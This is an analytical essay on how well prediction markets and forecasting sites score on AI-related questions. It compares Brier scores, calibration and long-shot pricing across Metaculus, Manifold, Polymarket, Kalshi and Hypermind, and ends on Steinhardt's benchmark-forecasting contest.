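Forecasts in an earlier AI tournament scored better. Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks AI progress, ran the tournament between December 2018 and December 2019, with 100 questions that they expected policymakers to find useful. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes a talk in which Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus reported an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved by then. Many of the 100 were still open, and these were probably harder to forecast than the ones that had resolved.

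Metaculus does not seem to have published a newer score for AI questions alone, and more recent datasets cover all subjects together. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) reports a Brier score of 0.130 for the Metaculus crowd on 4,862 Yes/No questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which studies whether different language models make the same forecasting errors, reports 0.084 for the Community Prediction on 568 resolved questions and 0.100 on a subset of 414.

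These numbers don't show that the crowd has improved, because the 0.130 is an average over the whole time that questions were open, and scores depend heavily on when they are measured. For all questions resolved by March 2023, the Metaculus track record page showed a score of 0.126 averaged over all times and 0.092 on its default setting, which uses the forecast at resolution. The same change of setting lowered the score for the "Artificial intelligence" category from 0.237 to 0.198, a drop of 16% compared with 27% for all questions. So even at resolution, when much of the news was known, the median forecast on these AI questions was worse than the median forecast on all questions averaged over the time they were open.

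### What the 2026 Manifold study measured

Manifold has far more resolved AI questions. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in August, is the largest analysis that reports results for AI questions separately. The author had Opus 5, a language model from the company Anthropic, download every resolved Yes/No market on the site, with its price history and total trading volume. The analysis excluded markets that resolved within seven days of creation and markets with fewer than three traders, which together made up about a third of the total.

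The author then recorded each market's price three days after creation, halfway between creation and resolution, and three days before resolution. Early prices clustered around 50%. By the last reading, most had moved close to 0% or 100%, and more were near 0% because only about 36% of Manifold's markets resolve Yes.

Averaged over the calibration curve, prices exceeded the share of Yes outcomes by about 8 percentage points in the early snapshot, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near resolution. Early prices were too high at every price level, so the error is not the favorite–longshot bias. The author did not know the cause.

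Manifold's default opening price of 50% probably explains much of its markets' bias toward Yes. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied about 17,000 Manifold markets, some about the creator's own life and some about outside events. At least 90% of each kind opened at the default. In the main sample of 6,272 markets on outside events, the average opening price was 49.4% but only 41.9% resolved Yes, a gap of 7.5 points before anyone had traded. The gap had shrunk to 0.9 points by the last price before closing. Human traders other than the creator lowered these prices by 4.5 points on average in the first day, so much of the correction is quick, but a market with little trading may keep part of its starting error for weeks.

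Personal questions raise the site-wide average bias. The tag for New Year's resolutions in 2024 covers 6,082 markets in the August study, of which only 16.3% resolved Yes. Its early skill score was −0.277, meaning the prices did much worse than a constant forecast of 16.3%, and the author suspects that this one tag accounts for much of the overall bias. Chen and colleagues found that on the first day traders barely lowered the prices of markets about people's goals, although fewer than half of those goals were met. Most AI questions concern outside events, so their bias is probably smaller than the site-wide figure.

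### How Manifold's AI markets did

The author also calculated skill scores for the 100 topics with the most markets. A topic's Brier score equals r(1 − r) × (1 − skill score), where r is the topic's base rate and r(1 − r) is the Brier score of always forecasting r. For the AI topic, r is 0.318 and r(1 − r) is 0.217, so the early skill score of 0.165 gives an early Brier score of 0.217 × 0.835, or 0.181. The table lists the other topics' skill scores, with Brier scores calculated the same way in parentheses.

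| Topic | Markets | Base rate | Early | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 0.318 | 0.165 (0.181) | 0.312 (0.149) | 0.637 (0.079) |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.368 | 0.156 (0.196) | 0.295 (0.164) | 0.631 (0.086) |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.336 | 0.230 (0.172) | 0.402 (0.133) | 0.683 (0.071) |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.244 | 0.109 (0.164) | 0.275 (0.134) | 0.656 (0.063) |
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.356 | 0.253 (0.171) | 0.382 (0.142) | 0.671 (0.075) |

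On this record, crowds forecast AI about as well as a typical topic. AI ranks 42nd of the 100 topics by early skill, next to sports (0.169) and a little above economics (0.151). Forecasts on US politics are clearly better at the start, but the difference nearly disappears by the last snapshot. AI ranks well above the topics near the bottom, such as gaming (0.023) and mathematics (0.050), which doesn't support the suggestion from the 2023 Metaculus scores that crowds have particular trouble with AI.

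AI safety has the best early Brier score in the table but the worst early skill. Only 24.4% of its markets resolve Yes, so forecasting 24.4% on every market would score 0.184, and the traders improved on that only slightly. The estimates for small topics are also imprecise. If single-question scores vary about as much as in the 64-question example above, the 95% margin on AI safety's early skill is about ±0.11, which is as large as the skill itself. The margin for the AI topic is about ±0.03. Both margins would be wider if they accounted for the many markets that depend on the same events.

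Removing the early overpricing would hardly change the AI scores. If AI markets share the full site-wide bias of 8 points, correcting it would lower their early Brier score from 0.181 to about 0.175, because a uniform error of that size adds 0.08², or 0.0064. Most of the remaining error comes from early prices failing to separate the events that will happen from those that will not. Chen and colleagues found the same limit in markets on personal goals, where a correction learned from older markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%.

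### Trading volume and market lifespan

Accuracy on Manifold rose with total trading volume between 100 and 10,000 mana, and the first 1,000 mana brought most of the gain. Markets with very little trading were only slightly more accurate than the base rate. Above 10,000 mana, accuracy stopped improving, and it got worse in the two earlier snapshots.

One explanation, suggested by Opus 5, is that the largest markets concern elections and World Cups, which are inherently uncertain, but election markets are among the more predictable in the study's topic table. A commenter proposed that entertaining questions attract more bets and are harder to forecast. Trading may also stop early on questions with obvious answers and continue to the end on close contests, in which case high volume would partly be a sign of a hard question. The study cannot separate these explanations because it used each market's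 final volume for all three snapshots.

A market's lifespan, measured from creation to resolution, made a bigger difference. Three days after creation, markets that would take a year to resolve contained essentially no information beyond their base rate. Three days before resolution, the long-lived markets, which had started with the lowest skill, had the highest. The author was puzzled that the gap between early and late skill grew with lifespan.

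The timing of the snapshots explains at least part of the gap between the early and late curves. In a market that is open for seven days, the early snapshot falls on day 3 and the late one on day 4, so the two can hardly differ. In a market that is open for a year, they fall on day 3 and day 362. A question such as "Will the company release its model by 31 December?" is very uncertain on 4 January and almost settled on 28 December. Longer markets leave more time for news between the snapshots, so the curves would move apart even if traders were equally good at every kind of question.

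The author advises looking for markets that last at least 20 days and have at least 350 mana of volume. Short markets with 175 mana or less had poor skill even near resolution. The only groups with negative skill were thinly traded markets measured many months before resolution. Skill near zero is better than it sounds, because skill is measured against the base rate that each group turned out to have, which a reader looking at a new market does not yet know.

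### The look-ahead flaw

A commenter pointed out that both filters used information from the future. Three days after a market opens, nobody knows how many traders it will attract or, for many questions, how soon it will resolve. The author accepted the objection.

The lifespan filter can produce overpricing where there is none. Imagine 100 markets on whether various laboratories will release a model by a deadline. On day three every market stands at 40%, which is exactly right, since 40 of the models will come out in time. Suppose that eight of them come out between day four and day six:

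1. Those eight markets resolve Yes within a week of opening, so the filter removes them.
2. The sample now holds 92 markets, of which 32 resolve Yes and 60 resolve No.
3. The share of Yes outcomes is 32/92, or 35%, and the 40% prices look 5 points too high.

About 12 such releases would create the full 8 points. That many releases in the first week are unlikely when the deadline is a year away, but quite possible when it is ten days away. Markets usually resolve No only at their deadline, so the filter removes few of those unless the deadline falls within that week.

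Near resolution, the distortion can run the other way. A snapshot taken three days before resolution includes every surprise release, at a time when the price may still be 40%. Markets about to expire without a release will be priced close to zero. Nearly all the 40% prices in such a sample therefore resolve Yes, which makes them look far too low. Some of the apparent improvement in calibration from 8 points to 1 could come from two errors that offset each other. Readers also cannot apply the late figures directly to an open market, because they don't know whether it will resolve in three days.

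The author first planned to filter by each market's scheduled closing date, then found that Manifold overwrites this date when a market resolves early. The author could have based the trader filter on the first three days, but that might have removed too many markets. After finding it hard to avoid the flaw while keeping the same markets in all three snapshots, the author hid the post as a draft. No corrected version seems to have appeared.

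Chen and colleagues, who did not require a minimum lifespan, also found that opening prices were too high, by about the same amount. They also took prices at fixed times after creation from all the sampled markets still open then, which avoids the problem with the lifespan filter. The effects of volume and lifespan have not been confirmed in this way. The AI skill scores are probably roughly the right size, because the two filters applied equally to every topic and AI's place in the middle of the list does not depend much on them. But the filters could have distorted the scores more for topics with many sudden Yes resolutions, such as product releases.

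### Comparing sites on the same questions

The AI scores of 0.207 on Metaculus and 0.149 midway on Manifold can't be used to rank the two sites, because the questions and the moments of scoring differ. The developer wasabipesto also cautions that some sites automatically open dozens of markets a day on whether a number will fall in a given range, while others have fewer questions that run longer and are more uncertain.

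To compare sites on the same questions, wasabipesto launched Brier.fyi in 2025 as the successor to Calibration City. It links equivalent markets on Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket after checking their resolution criteria. It began with 931 linked markets, and one month before closing, 62% of them had forecasts within 30 percentage points of the correct answer. Kalshi led overall, but only by a few percent, and Manifold ranked low. No site was best on every topic. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus was best on scientific questions.

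Brier.fyi's science result is the closest of these results to AI, and it seems to conflict with the claim, disputed in 2023, that Metaculus forecasts AI poorly. But Metaculus could be the best available source on science and still be poor on AI, either because AI is harder to forecast than other sciences or because the other sites would have done worse on the same questions.

An older comparison had a similar result. A bot had copied questions from Metaculus to Manifold, and a Metaculus employee scored 64 of them (not the 64 AI questions) over the period when they were open on both sites. Metaculus had an average score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, where lower is better, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64. A difference this consistent would be very unlikely by chance if the questions were independent, but many were related because they concerned the war in Ukraine. The person running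 the bot had also chosen the questions by personal preference, mostly from subjects popular on Metaculus, and they attracted many more forecasters there than on Manifold. The comparison shows that a large crowd without stakes can beat a small play-money market, but it is little evidence about AI questions.

Good Judgment, which sells its superforecasters' forecasts, reports a similar test against a real-money market. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, the superforecasters averaged 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159 on the interest-rate decisions of four central banks. The comparison uses 1,756 daily forecasts, but forecasts of the same meeting on successive days are nearly the same observation, so the relevant sample size is the number of meetings, which is far smaller.

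### Hypermind's report on itself

In July 2026, Hypermind, a play-money site that opened in 2014, published a report on its own accuracy, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026). The report analyzes 1,141 resolved markets and about a million trades. Everyone on the site starts with the same amount of play money and cannot get more, so poor forecasters lose influence. The best forecasters share yearly cash prizes, which totaled 72,000 euros over the whole period.

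Hypermind's two-outcome markets scored 0.249, averaged over each market's life. The report sums the errors on both sides, so this is about 0.125 on the scale used here, a skill score of 50% against equal odds. The base rate is a harder benchmark to beat, and the data allow that comparison for the Yes/No markets. Of these, 62% resolved No, so forecasting the base rate every time would score 0.38 × 0.62, or 0.236. Hypermind scored 0.111 on these markets after halving, so its skill against the base rate is about 53%. The report instead compares Hypermind with a forecaster who always says 0%, a weak benchmark that Hypermind easily beats.

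Servan-Schreiber compares Hypermind with real-money sites using 259 Polymarket and 183 Kalshi markets from Brier.fyi, scored at their midpoints. Hypermind's score is 0.119, Polymarket's 0.165 and Kalshi's 0.199. After reweighting to Hypermind's mix of topics, Polymarket's score is 0.155 and Kalshi's 0.151. The individual questions are not matched, and the report concludes only that Hypermind is in the same range as the other two. Even that comparison may be biased in Hypermind's favor, because Hypermind split each market with several possible winners into separate claims. In a race with ten candidates, at least nine of those claims resolve No, and most are easy to forecast.

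The three sites are also similarly calibrated. The average gap between price and outcome at the midpoint is 1.8 percentage points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. Kalshi's figure largely reflects a single price range, since 88% of its 347,373 markets stood between 45% and 50% at the midpoint. Hypermind's error is within its margin of sampling error, and the report presents it as indistinguishable from perfect calibration. However, 3,371 outcomes are too few to distinguish perfect calibration from a real error of about one percentage point.

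The report supports its main claim, that traders need not risk their own money for prices to be accurate, but it provides little evidence about AI. Politics and geopolitics make up 70% of Hypermind's markets, and economics another 21%. Science, technology and health account for 4%, or about 46 markets, only some of which can be about AI. The Brier.fyi samples include roughly 28 markets in these categories from Polymarket and 37 from Kalshi. Polymarket's score on them is 0.103 and Kalshi's is 0.192, a difference that could be due to chance in samples this small.

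### The datasets compared

Real-money exchanges have the most data, but the least that can be identified as being about AI. Le's classification has no AI category. On Polymarket, it groups technology launches with celebrity events and meme markets in a residual class that contains 42.5% of the site's markets. Scores are Brier scores unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Dataset | Platform | Questions | AI share | Score | Main flaw |
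|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Metaculus | 64 Yes/No, 88 numeric | All | 0.207; numeric questions 0.096 on the continuous score | Too few questions to test calibration |
| Grilo, one category | Metaculus | 46 | All | 0.234 | Omits 18 other AI questions |
| *Measurement in AI Policy* | Metaculus | Resolved part of 100 | All | 0.146 | Covers only the quickest to resolve |
| *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* | Manifold | 4,215 on AI | All of these | 0.181 early, 0.149 midway, 0.079 late | Filters use later information |
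| Chen and colleagues, outside events | Manifold | 6,272 | Not separated | 0.049 at the last price | Last price may follow the news |
| *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* | Metaculus | 4,862 | Not separated | 0.130 | Mixes all subjects |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Metaculus | 568 | Not separated | 0.084 | Mixes all subjects |
| wasabipesto, Brier.fyi | Four sites | 931 linked markets | Not separated | 62% within 30 points a month before closing | No separate result for AI |
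| Questions copied by a bot | Metaculus and Manifold | 64 | Not separated | 0.084 and 0.107 | Hand-picked, many on one war |
| Servan-Schreiber | Hypermind | 1,141 | Under 5% | 0.119 midway | Company assessing itself |
| Good Judgment | Polymarket and superforecasters | 1,756 daily forecasts | None | 0.159 and 0.135 | Company assessing itself, few separate events |
| Le | Kalshi and Polymarket | 429,000 contracts | Not separated | Kalshi recalibration slopes from 0.69 to 1.83 | No AI category |

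## Whether unlikely AI outcomes are overpriced in real-money markets

According to the Taiwanese news story *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026), a Polymarket contract that would pay a dollar if Meta had the best AI model at the end of October 2026 cost 3.5 cents in the middle of that month. If the favorite–longshot bias affects AI contracts, Meta's real chance was lower than 3.5%. People who bought cheap contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi have generally lost money, and Polymarket's technology contracts fit that pattern. But none of the large studies separates AI from other subjects.

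### Three averages of the same trades

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. Their long shots are purchases below 10 cents, and their favorites are purchases at 90 cents or more. A No contract can also be a long shot, if someone pays 8 cents for it because the event is nearly certain. For every purchase in a market that had resolved, they calculated the return to a buyer who held the contract to the end, before fees:

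Return = (payoff − price) / price

An 8-cent contract returns 1,150% if it pays a dollar and −100% if it does not. A few wins can therefore outweigh many losses, and the average return depends on how the purchases are weighted.

| What gets equal weight | Long-shot return | 95% interval | Favorite return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.3% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.8% |
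| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.4% |

An event here is a group of related contracts under one heading, such as one contract for each company that might have the best AI model.

The same set of trades can include both positive and negative returns on long shots. For example, suppose that every long shot costs 5 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Twenty events concern a release date and have one long shot each, and two of the 20 win. These contracts cost $1 in total and pay $2, a return of +100%. Ten other events concern a leaderboard and have ten long shots each, and two of the 100 win. These contracts cost $5 in total and pay $2, a return of −60%.

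1. With equal weight for contracts, all 120 together cost $6 and pay $4, so the return is −33%.
2. With equal weight for events, twenty events at +100% and ten that average −60% give a return of +47%.
3. With equal weight for dollars, suppose that traders buy ten times as much of each leaderboard contract. They spend $51 and receive $22, so the return is −57%.

Polymarket's real figures move for the same reasons. Counting every event equally raises the average by 10.3 percentage points, because long shots did worse in events with many contracts. Weighting each event by the money traders spent on its long shots then lowers the average by 23.4 points, because most of that money went to events where long shots did badly. How the researchers weight contracts within an event makes almost no difference.

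The average over contracts is the most natural of the three for judging whether a single cheap contract is overpriced. The average over dollars describes what long-shot buyers lost as a group. Both have weaknesses that appear only in the study's appendices. Without the ten largest events, the average return over dollars changes from −19.3% to −10.6%. The average over contracts depends on the newest contracts. Among long shots scheduled to close at least 90 days before the data end, a group that excludes nearly everything due in 2026, the average return was +30.7% over contracts but still −24.4% over dollars.

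The number of contracts in an event is not a simple guide to whether long shots are overpriced either. Monthly AI leaderboard events have had about 25 contracts. In events with 11 to 25 contracts, long shots lost 15% on average when all contracts are weighted equally, but gained 32% when all events are weighted equally. In events with two to five contracts, long shots gained about 40% or more under both weightings.

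### A large percentage loss can be a small error

The average return can be negative even when prices are too low on average. Suppose that some contracts cost 1 cent and never pay, and an equal number cost 8 cents and pay 11% of the time. Their returns are −100% and +37.5%, which average −31%. Yet the average price is 4.5 cents and 5.5% of the contracts pay, so prices are one percentage point too low on average.

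The pattern was similar on Polymarket. With each contract weighted equally, buyers of long shots lost an average of 6.3%, even though the long shots paid off 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe pooled all the purchases, the price error and the return were both negative, but the error was tiny. Buyers paid an average of 1.17 cents for long shots that paid off about 0.94% of the time. Someone using the price for planning would not notice the difference, though a trader making thousands of such purchases would.

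The larger errors were in the middle of the price range. Contracts that traders bought at 35 to 40 cents paid off 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those at 60 to 65 cents paid off 7.3 points more often. Below 10 cents, the error was never more than about half a point. If AI contracts followed the site-wide pattern, the October 2026 prices for Anthropic (23%) and Google (70%) would need larger corrections, in percentage points, than Meta's price of 3.5%.

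### Technology contracts on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compare seven subjects, of which technology is the closest to AI, though AI is only part of it. Technology includes 4,308 contracts in 1,016 events and accounts for 1.1% of the money spent on the site.

| What gets equal weight | Technology long shots | 95% interval | Technology favorites | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −20.7% | −35.7% to −5.6% | +0.8% | +0.5% to +1.2% |
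| Each dollar spent | −18.9% | −42.3% to +4.5% | +0.8% | +0.2% to +1.5% |

All four estimates have the signs that the favorite–longshot bias predicts, but the dollar-weighted loss on long shots is uncertain and could be a small gain. The bias is clearer in crypto and politics, where the intervals for both averages exclude zero.

The study does not report a technology return that weights each event equally. For the whole site, weighting events equally reversed the sign of the average return. The weighting could matter at least as much for technology, where events average 4.2 contracts, compared with 2.4 across all events. The study also plots technology prices against outcomes but does not give an average probability error for long shots. Low-priced technology contracts could therefore have paid off as often as their prices implied, or more often, despite the 20.7% loss.

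It is also unclear how many AI contracts carry the technology label. Polyguana's archive of finished Polymarket contracts lists *Will Tencent have the top AI model on December 31?* under finance. If the research data also labels some AI contracts as finance, those contracts fall in a category where long shots had a very different record from those in technology. Finance long shots lost 2.6% when each contract is weighted equally and 72% when each dollar is.

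An average loss of 20.7% would mean that a 3.5-cent contract pays off about 2.8% of the time. The interval around that loss gives a range of 2.2% to 3.3%. This conversion is rough because the average covers every price from a fraction of a cent to 10 cents.

### Makers and takers on Kalshi

The losses on Kalshi were larger. Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 contracts from 12,403 events between 2021 and April 2025. They included only contracts with at least $1,000 of trading in markets that were open for a day or more, and recorded one price a day for up to ten days before closing. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees. Those who bought contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

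They also fitted a straight line to the gap between prices and outcomes. With both numbers in percent, it comes to:

Share that pay off = 1.034 × price − 1.74

The line gives a contract priced at 5 cents a 3.4% chance of paying out, so buyers lose 31% on average before fees. It gives a 2-cent contract a 0.3% chance, so buyers lose more than 80%. It gives a 95-cent contract a 96.5% chance. The average error is again less than two percentage points at either end, but that is most of the price of a very cheap contract.

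Kalshi's records also show who proposed each trade. A maker posts an offer and waits, while a taker accepts an existing offer and pays more to trade immediately. Across all prices, makers lost an average of 9.6% per contract and takers lost 31.5%. Takers bought 56.5% of the contracts priced at 10 cents or less. Makers also lost money on these contracts, but they earned an average of 2.6% on contracts that cost 50 cents or more.

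The same difference appears on Polymarket. Averaged across contracts, long-shot buyers' losses were 3.5% if they had posted the offer and 31.2% if they had accepted someone else's. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted by dollars instead, the losses were 17.6% and 22.2%, a much smaller gap.

Part of a taker's loss comes from the bid-ask spread, not from any error in the displayed probability. Suppose the best bid for a contract is 2 cents and the best ask is 4 cents, so Polymarket displays the midpoint, 3%. If 3% is the true probability, a taker who pays 4 cents still loses 25% on average. Anyone correcting a displayed midpoint should therefore expect a smaller error than takers' losses suggest.

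Bürgi and colleagues have no AI category, but they find a favorite–longshot bias in both heavily and lightly traded markets. It was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024. Among their named categories, the bias is strongest in crypto and too weak to distinguish from zero in politics and entertainment. The fitted lines for politics and entertainment show Yes overpriced at nearly every price, which looks more like the overpricing of Yes on Manifold than like a favorite–longshot bias.

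### Subject, time and trade size

Le ranks the subjects differently, finding the strongest bias on Kalshi in politics, where Bürgi and colleagues could not clearly detect one. The two studies cover different periods before closing and weight prices differently. Le's slopes give more weight to large trades, while Bürgi and colleagues count one price per contract per day. The weighting matters in politics because prices there are too close to 50%, especially in large trades. The recalibration slope is 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100.

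On Kalshi, the slope averaged over subjects and trade sizes rises with time to resolution, from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 at more than a month. The last two columns of this table convert a price of 10 cents into a probability, using the slopes from more than a month before resolution and an intercept of zero.

| Subject | Kalshi slope, 1–2 days ahead | Kalshi slope, over a month | Polymarket slope, over a month | 10 cents on Kalshi | 10 cents on Polymarket |
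|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.73 | 1.08 | 2% | 8% |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.74 | 1.34 | 2% | 5% |
| Crypto | 1.21 | 1.36 | 1.07 | 5% | 9% |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.20 | – | 7% | – |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.37 | – | 5% | – |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 0.96 | – | 11% | – |

Le does not estimate a slope for AI or technology. Based on the slopes for other subjects, a 10-cent AI contract two months from resolution might have a real chance of between 2% and 11%. Including the intercepts, which are not always close to zero, would widen this range. None of these slopes comes from contracts as cheap as Meta's.

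The effect of time could partly reflect which contracts exist at each distance. For example, a contract on tomorrow's temperature has no price from two months ago. Le checked this with 2,859 Kalshi contracts that traded at every stage, from more than a month ahead to the last day. The slope still rose with distance in politics (from 1.34 to 1.63) and sports (from 0.89 to 1.37), but the results for crypto and weather were erratic. AI contracts that stay open for months may therefore have more of this bias than monthly ones, but the differences between subjects and exchanges make it hard to guess how much more.

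Large trades do not have a consistent effect either. In politics, large and small trades differ clearly only on Kalshi, and in sports they do not differ reliably on either exchange.

### Why cheap contracts might cost too much

Researchers have proposed several causes of the bias, and the trading records count against the simplest version of each.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the tenth of accounts with the strongest past preference for long shots, adjusting for how much and what they traded. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's long-shot purchases by value and lost 22.0% on them. Other accounts lost 20.3% on theirs. The losses were similar, but most traders could still share a mild taste for long odds.

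Buyers may also have a reason to pay more than a contract's chance of winning justifies, because they can sell it before it resolves. 吳 reports that Meta's price rose from about 1.5 to 3.5 cents after the company introduced its Muse Wonder models. Anyone who bought at 1.5 cents could have sold for more than double without Meta ever leading the ranking. In the Polymarket data, purchases that the buyer later resold earned an average of 9%, while long shots with no recorded resale lost 53%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of selling, because people sell after good news and get stuck with contracts that have become worthless. But it does show that losses at resolution are not the same as trading losses.

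**Misjudged probabilities.** Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders' average belief is slightly too close to 50%:

Average belief = true chance + β × (50% − true chance)

Bürgi and colleagues find that the model fits the returns on Kalshi when β is between 0.06 and 0.12. At their preferred value of 0.09, traders think on average that an event with a 3% chance has a 7.2% chance. If β is zero, meaning traders don't misjudge the chances, the model predicts that makers earn their best returns on cheap contracts, but makers lost money on them. The researchers conclude that some misjudgment by traders is needed to explain the data.

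That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that traders' beliefs have the same spread, a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points, whether an event is likely or unlikely. For an event with a true chance of 3%, about a quarter of traders would put the chance below zero. Bürgi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed spread drives the prediction for β = 0, so a model with more realistic disagreement might need less misjudgment or none.

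The Polymarket data also fit this explanation poorly at low prices. If people overrate small chances, the errors should be largest near 0 and 100 cents, but they are largest between 35 and 65 cents. Misjudgment therefore explains an overpriced AI contract better at 35 cents than at 3 cents.

In Manski's model, unlikely events can be overpriced when traders have different opinions and information, even if their average belief is correct. This explanation does not require a group of reckless or inexperienced buyers, which fits the results from Polymarket, where the least experienced fifth of accounts lost 38% on long shots and the most experienced fifth still lost 22%.

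Heavy trading does not remove the losses either. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted long-shot purchases into four groups by how much the contract had already traded. The most heavily traded group lost 28.7%, while the other three each lost between 4% and 7%. They point to a theory that predicts this. As more well-informed people bet, a majority for the favorite becomes stronger evidence that it will win, but the price reflects only each side's share of the money. Sellers might also know something that buyers do not, but neither study can test this because the trading records do not show what anyone knew.

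A trader who thinks Meta's 3.5-cent contract is worth 2.5 cents can bet against it by buying No for 96.5 cents. The expected profit is one cent, or about 1%, before any fee. Many traders will not bother, especially because a rare loss costs them the whole 96.5 cents. Bürgi and colleagues suggest similar reasons why traders have not eliminated the bias on Kalshi. The amounts on offer are small, and the makers' average profit of 2.6% on contracts above 50 cents comes with a standard deviation of 33%.

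*Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) covers events that each list seven to eleven possible temperature ranges for one city and day. Exactly one range wins, as in markets on which company will top an AI leaderboard. Two days ahead, the cheap ranges were overpriced by about 0.9 cents. A simulated strategy of betting against every cheap range 30 to 48 hours ahead won 97.8% of the time in July 2026, but it lost 0.1% before fees and 0.2% after.

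Other tests give less support to the idea that trading costs keep long shots overpriced. On events where only one outcome can win, Polymarket can let traders post one dollar of collateral for a whole set of Yes contracts instead of one dollar for each. This makes it cheaper to sell all the long shots at once, so they should be less overpriced. But long shots lost 7.8% in events with this feature and 5.9% in the others, weighting each contract equally. The two groups of events also differ in other ways, so this does not prove that cheaper selling has no effect.

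Fees alone can produce a form of the bias in buyers' returns. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows this with a model in which prices would equal the true probabilities if there were no fees. But fees cannot be the full explanation, because the losses on both exchanges appear even before fees are deducted.

Minimum prices can make unlikely outcomes look more likely than they are, which matters in markets that list many AI companies. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, the lowest price on Kalshi was 1 cent. If a company has a 0.1% chance of leading a ranking, anyone who buys its contract for 1 cent loses 90% of the money on average. Ten such companies at 1 cent each would appear to have a combined 10% chance, when the true figure is 1%. Polymarket allows smaller price steps. In December 2025 it showed Tencent at 0.05 cents, and Polyguana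 records a gap of 0.1 cents between bid and ask, so the displayed price was just the midpoint between zero and the lowest possible offer.

Differences of opinion combined with small rewards for selling seem to explain the evidence best, because the losses are widespread and the errors at low prices are small. Both conditions probably hold for AI contracts too, which is a reason to expect some overpricing but does not show how much to correct for it.

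### The monthly "best AI model" contracts

Polymarket's monthly contracts on which company has the best AI model would allow a more direct test. Each month's event lists many companies, and the one whose model leads a public ranking wins, with ties broken alphabetically. A simple check is to count the winners among companies whose contracts cost less than 10 cents about a month before the event ended.

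In a post on the AI site Hugging Face, Mousterou (2025) recorded the prices on 3 January 2025 of contracts for the end of that month. Archive pages such as Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* and *Which company has the best AI model end of February* list the winners of later contracts.

| Contract ends | Early prices | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Google 83%, OpenAI 13%, Anthropic 2%, xAI 1%, Meta under 1%, others 2% | – | Mousterou |
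| December 2025 | – | Google won | Polyguana |
| January 2026 | – | Google won | Accrue |
| February 2026 | – | Google lost | Accrue |
| October 2026 | Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5%, OpenAI under 1% (mid-month) | – | 吳 |

No row has both early prices and a result. The two reports with early prices came out before their contracts resolved, and the archive pages do not have prices from a month earlier, so these sources are not enough to tell how often an outcome priced under 10 cents won. February 2026 would be an interesting month to complete because Google lost after winning the previous two contracts. That result would count as a long-shot win only if the winner had traded below 10 cents in late January.

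In the archives, contracts on Meituan and Mistral account for $14.8 million of the $29.0 million traded on the January 2026 event, and both companies lost. Google's contract had $1.7 million. In December 2025, Microsoft's contract had $8.7 million, about twice as much as Google's. These totals do not mean that many people expected Meituan or Microsoft to win, since each trade has a buyer on each side. Some of the volume may come from people who buy No at 99 cents or more to collect a small, nearly certain profit.

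Even a complete table would be weak evidence on whether long shots are overpriced. In January 2025, the outcomes priced under 10 cents cost about 6 cents in total. In October 2026, everyone except Google and Anthropic had a combined chance of about 7% at market prices. If the combined price were 6 cents every month and exactly right, a long shot would win about once every 17 months, and two years would pass without such a win 23% of the time. If long shots cost twice what they should, so that their real chance was 3% a month, two years would pass without a win 48% of the time. Seeing no wins in two years would therefore be only about twice as likely if long shots were badly overpriced as if they were priced correctly.

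If prices were fair, the chance of seeing no long-shot win would fall below 5% only after about four years. This calculation treats the months as independent, but a company that leads the ranking one month often starts the next month in the lead.

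## Whether forecasters expect too much or too little AI progress

Forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated AI benchmark scores, but on Yes/No questions about AI developments they have tended to expect too much progress. Both patterns are based on a small number of independent events, so the causes of the individual misses matter as much as the number of misses.

### Steinhardt's contest

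In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
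| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The results on MATH and MMLU were far out in the tails of the forecasts. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the crowd did not expect AI to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt, whose group created MATH, was surprised that the forecast was that high.

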